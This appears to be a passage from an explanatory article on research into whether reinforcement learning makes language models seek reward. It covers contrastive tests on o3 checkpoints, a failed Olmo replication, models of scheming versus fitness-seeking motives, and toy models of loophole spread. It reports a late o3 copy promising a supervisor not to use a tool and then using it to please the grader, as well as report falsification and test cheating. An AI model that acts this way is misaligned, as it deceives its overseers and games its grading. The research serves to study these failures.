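Redwood had already noticed that gpt-oss-120b adopted reward-seeking faster than Kimi K2.5 and reasoned about it more explicitly. The measurements support this. They also suggest that the models had learned more than a narrow trick, since the documents never mentioned editing test files, and a habit of editing them wouldn't make a model change how it builds lists. Kimi's results were less consistent on other tasks, and on one set some of its gaps were negative.

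### The trend across the o3 run

For the o3 checkpoints, the researchers used three features of coding style: list comprehensions or for-loops, double or single quotation marks, and whether a program handles errors gracefully or stops when one occurs. They chose these features because, for each, neither option is generally correct. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional EU law, which the researchers expected to matter least. Four parties make six pairs, so each checkpoint needed 3 × 6 × 2 = 36 fine-tuned copies, or 144 for the four checkpoints.

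The researchers ran these copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. In ten of the sets, the code was part of an ethical dilemma, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but they scored only the code's style. They expected such situations to make models reason more about what was being graded.

The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over all 14, grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the grader was set against users, the leadership or EU law. When neither side was the grader, the gap changed comparatively little. The trend was clearest on the short Python tasks and on a task that involved breaking a promise. It was weaker and more mixed on two other sets, perhaps because the models recalled the documents less often there.

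Højmark and colleagues examined whether the rise occurred because later checkpoints had learned the documents better, or because longer reasoning gave them more chance to remember the documents. They found that neither explanation was adequate. The small changes in the other pairs are also some evidence against the first explanation, but they aren't conclusive, since a model that cared about neither users nor EU law would show no gap between them however well it knew their preferences.

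Each rate comes from a single fine-tuned copy. A test of how much this matters used five copies of a smaller model, each trained on a different sample of the same documents. Their final rates ranged only from 82% to 86%, a much smaller spread than most of the reported gaps. But any two samples shared over 80% of their documents, so entirely new documents might have produced more variation.

### Breaking a promise for the grader

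The researchers also tested whether beliefs about the grader affect o3's honesty, and not only harmless preferences such as which quotation marks to use. They gave o3 a coding task that it could complete only with a restricted editing tool. To get the access it needed, it had to promise a supervisor that it would never use the tool. It could then complete the task only by breaking its promise.

Before the test, one copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards completing the task by any means and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise in about 300 runs.

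| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

With about 300 runs per copy, even the early checkpoint's gap is too large to be chance. Believing that the grader rewarded completion multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and 68 at the late one.

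The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it had read any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewards completion therefore changed little, and nearly all of the effect came from learning that the grader rewards honesty, as we would expect if the model had already assumed that completing tasks would be rewarded. The 9% isn't entirely reassuring, because that copy was honest when it believed honesty would score well, even though it had learned that the leadership wanted the task done at all costs.

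At the early checkpoint, both copies broke their promises much less often than the original. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made both copies more honest, whatever they believed about the grader. The fine-tuning therefore has side effects, so the rates in the table aren't estimates of how often the original checkpoint would lie. The difference between the two copies is more informative, because both read about honesty and what they read differed mainly in who wanted honesty.

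In one run, a copy of the model from late in training recalled a document saying that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It considered admitting that it couldn't do the task, but reasoned that the grader runs unit tests and would mark the admission as a fail. It then promised not to use the tool, but used it. The researchers picked this example for its clarity. If the written reasoning reflects what determined the choice, the model was searching for reward, since it compared two actions by the verdict it expected for each. The 78-point gap is stronger evidence, but only for the claim that the model steers towards what it thinks the grader rewards. A learned rule such as "do what graders like" could produce the same gap without the model comparing actions.

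Work on another model suggests that such beliefs can affect a model's behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, in which researchers altered the model's activations to counteract its representation of the grader. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward during training.

In a second test of honesty, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, the gap between the two beliefs was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one. But these are fairly short tasks from a single training run, and we can't tell from the results whether the model aims at the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

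### A replication that found no effect

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reported trying the same method on Olmo 3 during a course in AI safety and not finding the increase in reward-seeking. Olmo 3 is one of the few models on which an outsider can run the experiment, because it is open and its developers have published checkpoints from before and after RL from verifiable rewards.

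The simplest explanation is that RL made o3 seek reward and didn't do the same to Olmo. The two models had different starting points and training tasks, and OpenAI's run was probably much larger. Kimi K2.5's gap rose by only 13 points even after it learned to cheat, so some models could plausibly show no measurable change after ordinary RL.

The test may also have worked less well on Olmo. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training settings many times before the method gave reliable results, and they warn that finding nothing in a new model could mean either that it doesn't seek reward or that the settings don't suit it. vigji also trained adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters, whereas Højmark and colleagues retrained all of o3's. Adapters alone can't account for the result, because the gpt-oss-120b and Kimi experiments used them too.

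One way to settle this would be to repeat Højmark and colleagues' check by training a copy of Olmo to please its grader and seeing whether the method detects that aim. If it does, the negative result for ordinary Olmo would be much more convincing. For now, the replication is a good reason not to assume that RL always has the effect it seems to have had on o3.

### Which motives earn high scores

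In 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the *behavioural selection model* to explain why some motives become common during training. It predicts that training will strengthen a pattern of thinking to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that gets it selected, for example by earning reward. How likely the pattern was at the start also matters, much as a prior does in Bayesian reasoning. Like Dennett's intentional stance, the model is a way to predict what an AI system will do from its motives, without assuming that the network contains a part corresponding to each one.

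As Christiano's objection to Turner implies, sincerely wanting to do the task isn't the motive that scores best when graders make mistakes. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of motive that could get the best possible score. The table's last column gives the response we would expect from each in the contrastive test.

| Motive | How it scores well | When beliefs about the grader change |
|---|---|---|
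| Fitness-seeking | Wants reward, or something closely tied to being selected | Follows the grader |
| Scheming | Wants something else in the long run and pleases the grader to gain influence or avoid being changed | Follows the grader while it expects oversight |
| Patchwork | Has many separate drives and habits that together happen to score well | Mostly carries on as before |

The late o3 checkpoint doesn't look like a pure patchwork, since its behaviour changed so much with its beliefs, but the test can't distinguish between the other two possibilities.

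A *counting argument* suggests that schemers should be the most common of the three. Almost any long-term aim gives a capable model a reason to please its grader for now, while far fewer aims amount to wanting reward. If models with these different aims all score equally, the argument goes, training is more likely to produce a schemer than a model that wants reward.

This argument wrongly treats every aim we can describe as equally likely. Training starts from a network that has learned from human writing and may already be inclined towards some aims over others. In CoinRun, we could list endless goals that coincide with reaching the right-hand end of the level, but we can't use the length of that list to predict which one a network will learn. A scheming model also has to work out that pleasing the grader serves its long-term aim, which takes extra reasoning in every task and gives it more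 chances to make mistakes.

The behavioural selection model explains an AI's motives by what training has strengthened. Another objection to it is that an AI that reasons at length about its own aims might change them. If its drives conflict, it could notice this and settle on a single principle. That principle might never have affected its behaviour in training, so knowing what earned reward wouldn't help us predict it. This objection matters more for agents that work for weeks and keep notes than for models doing short tasks like those in the o3 experiments.

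### How the starting point affects the outcome

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses simple mathematics to show how much RL can depend on its starting point. Suppose a model can do a task faithfully, exploit a loophole or fail. Faithful attempts earn 0.8 on average, because some tasks are too hard. The loophole always works, so it earns 1, and failing earns 0.

The model might start by working faithfully 10% of the time and using the loophole 1% of the time. The average reward is 0.09, and the pushes, calculated as before, are:

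- Faithful work: 0.10 × (0.8 − 0.09) = 0.071
- Loophole: 0.01 × (1 − 0.09) = 0.009

Training therefore favours faithful work at first, although the loophole scores higher. Once failures have disappeared, the model might work faithfully 99% of the time and use the loophole in the other 1%. The average score is then 0.802, which puts faithful work slightly below average. Its push is −0.002, while the push on the loophole is +0.002. With enough further training, the loophole becomes the dominant behaviour. A developer who stopped after failures disappeared but before the loophole spread would see a well-behaved model and could easily conclude that more of the same training would be safe.

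When two motives earn the same reward, the more common one tends to become even more common, as in the CoinRun example. But because RL learns from samples, luck in the first few updates can also decide which one becomes dominant. In Geodesic's simulations, some runs look identical throughout training but behave differently in new situations. These simulations are illustrations, not measurements of language models, and they cover only one task at a time.

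### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A motive that works on every task has an advantage when training covers many different tasks, which wouldn't appear if there were only one.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose each type of task has its own good habit, such as checking the units in a physics problem. The model uses the right habit in 10% of attempts and instead works out what the grader wants in 0.1%. Both earn a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, so the average reward is about 0.1. The push from one update is then about 0.09 toward the habit and about 0.0009 toward working out what the grader wants.

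If all the training uses a single type of task, the habit gains a hundred times as much from each update as working out what the grader rewards, and it soon dominates. But if the developer spreads 1,000 updates over 1,000 types of task, each task's habit gets only one update, worth 0.09, because learning to check units doesn't help with writing a database query. Working out what the grader rewards is useful in every task, so if the learning carries over, it benefits from all 1,000 updates. Its total gain is more than 0.9, because each update makes the next one slightly larger.

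In this example, reward-seeking gains as much as a typical habit once there are about 100 types of task, which is the ratio between the two starting probabilities. If reward-seeking started out half as common, it would need about 200. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the points where the two gain equally form a straight line, and *Physics of RL* finds a nearly straight boundary in its own model. A low starting probability therefore gives little lasting protection if developers keep adding new types of task.

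The calculation depends on the assumption that learning to please one grader helps with the next. If each grader required a separate skill, reward-seeking would lose its advantage. Other general motives, such as wanting to do whatever the user asked, could also benefit from variety, and would do equally well if graders never made mistakes. A comment on *Physics of RL* points out that the behavioural selection model left out how quickly a motive improves performance. A model that thinks explicitly about reward may be bad at getting it at first, but find effective strategies sooner than a model that doesn't.

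### Measuring the pressure on a trait

These arguments would be more useful if researchers could measure the pressures in actual training runs. In early December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. A trait here is anything a model does in some share of its attempts, such as reasoning about the grader. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo wrote the paper with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

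The two-answer example from the basics of RL gives a simple idea of what such a pressure is. If we divide a model's attempts into those with the trait and those without, and treat each group as one answer, then:

push on the trait = rate × (1 − rate) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

Suppose a model reasons about the grader in 10% of its attempts, and those attempts earn an average reward of 0.80, while the others average 0.75. The push towards reasoning about the grader is then 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.0045.

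The difference in reward could have more than one cause. Reasoning about the grader may help the model find the answer the grader wants. Or the model may reason about the grader more when it thinks for longer, and the extra thinking earns the reward. The trait would then spread only because it accompanies something else that is rewarded, as refusals did in the Alice and Bob experiment. A trait can also become more common in one kind of task because of rewards in another. Developers need to know which is happening, since fixing a faulty grader won't remove a trait that spreads because it accompanies something useful.

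Apollo Research and its co-authors report testing the framework on a range of RL pipelines and models. The framework also predicts that, with the same compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. The o3 results fit this prediction but don't test it, because all four checkpoints came from one run. A proper test would train copies of one model with equal compute, some on a few types of task and others on many, then compare how closely each copy follows its grader.

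### Rewarding good traits directly

Variety might also help developers. If RL can strengthen a general tendency to please graders, it might strengthen honesty in the same way. In 2026 Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI used RL to train models on realistic situations in fields including health, science and education. The situations called for traits such as truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk, and corrigibility (accepting correction from people). The models did better on most of more than 50 benchmarks than a comparison model trained with the same amount of compute.

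Because OpenAI hasn't published the details of its training data, Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to reproduce the result with open models and their own data. They trained GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps, using 16 answers to each of 32 prompts per step, or 51,200 answers in total. The model improved in fields the training had left out and on separate alignment tests. It also became harder to corrupt with prompts telling it to play a harmful character.

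Samyani and Jozdien found a much weaker effect on the other models they tried, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. They suspect that their synthetic data wasn't good enough to teach these newer models much, and that the models had less room to improve. Either explanation could be right, but we won't know how widely OpenAI's finding applies until someone gets a strong result on a newer model.

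These results count against the idea that RL can only make models worse, and they fit the evidence that rewarding exploits spreads bad behaviour. In both cases, rewarding a behaviour in some tasks changed what the model did in others. But it is unclear what the models learned. In a late-November post in *Puria's Shortform*, Puria (2026) urges humility about predicting the effects of training aimed at motives. A model that scores well for truthfulness may have come to value truth, or may have learned that graders tend to reward it. The benchmarks can't easily distinguish between these possibilities, because they have graders too.

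Researchers could apply the contrastive method to a model that has had beneficial-trait training. They would teach one copy that its grader rewards completing tasks by any means while its developers want honesty, and teach a second copy the reverse. If both copies kept their promises, the training would have produced honesty that doesn't depend on beliefs about the grader. If the first copy broke its promises as often as the late o3 checkpoint did, the model's good scores would mainly show that it knew what its graders rewarded.
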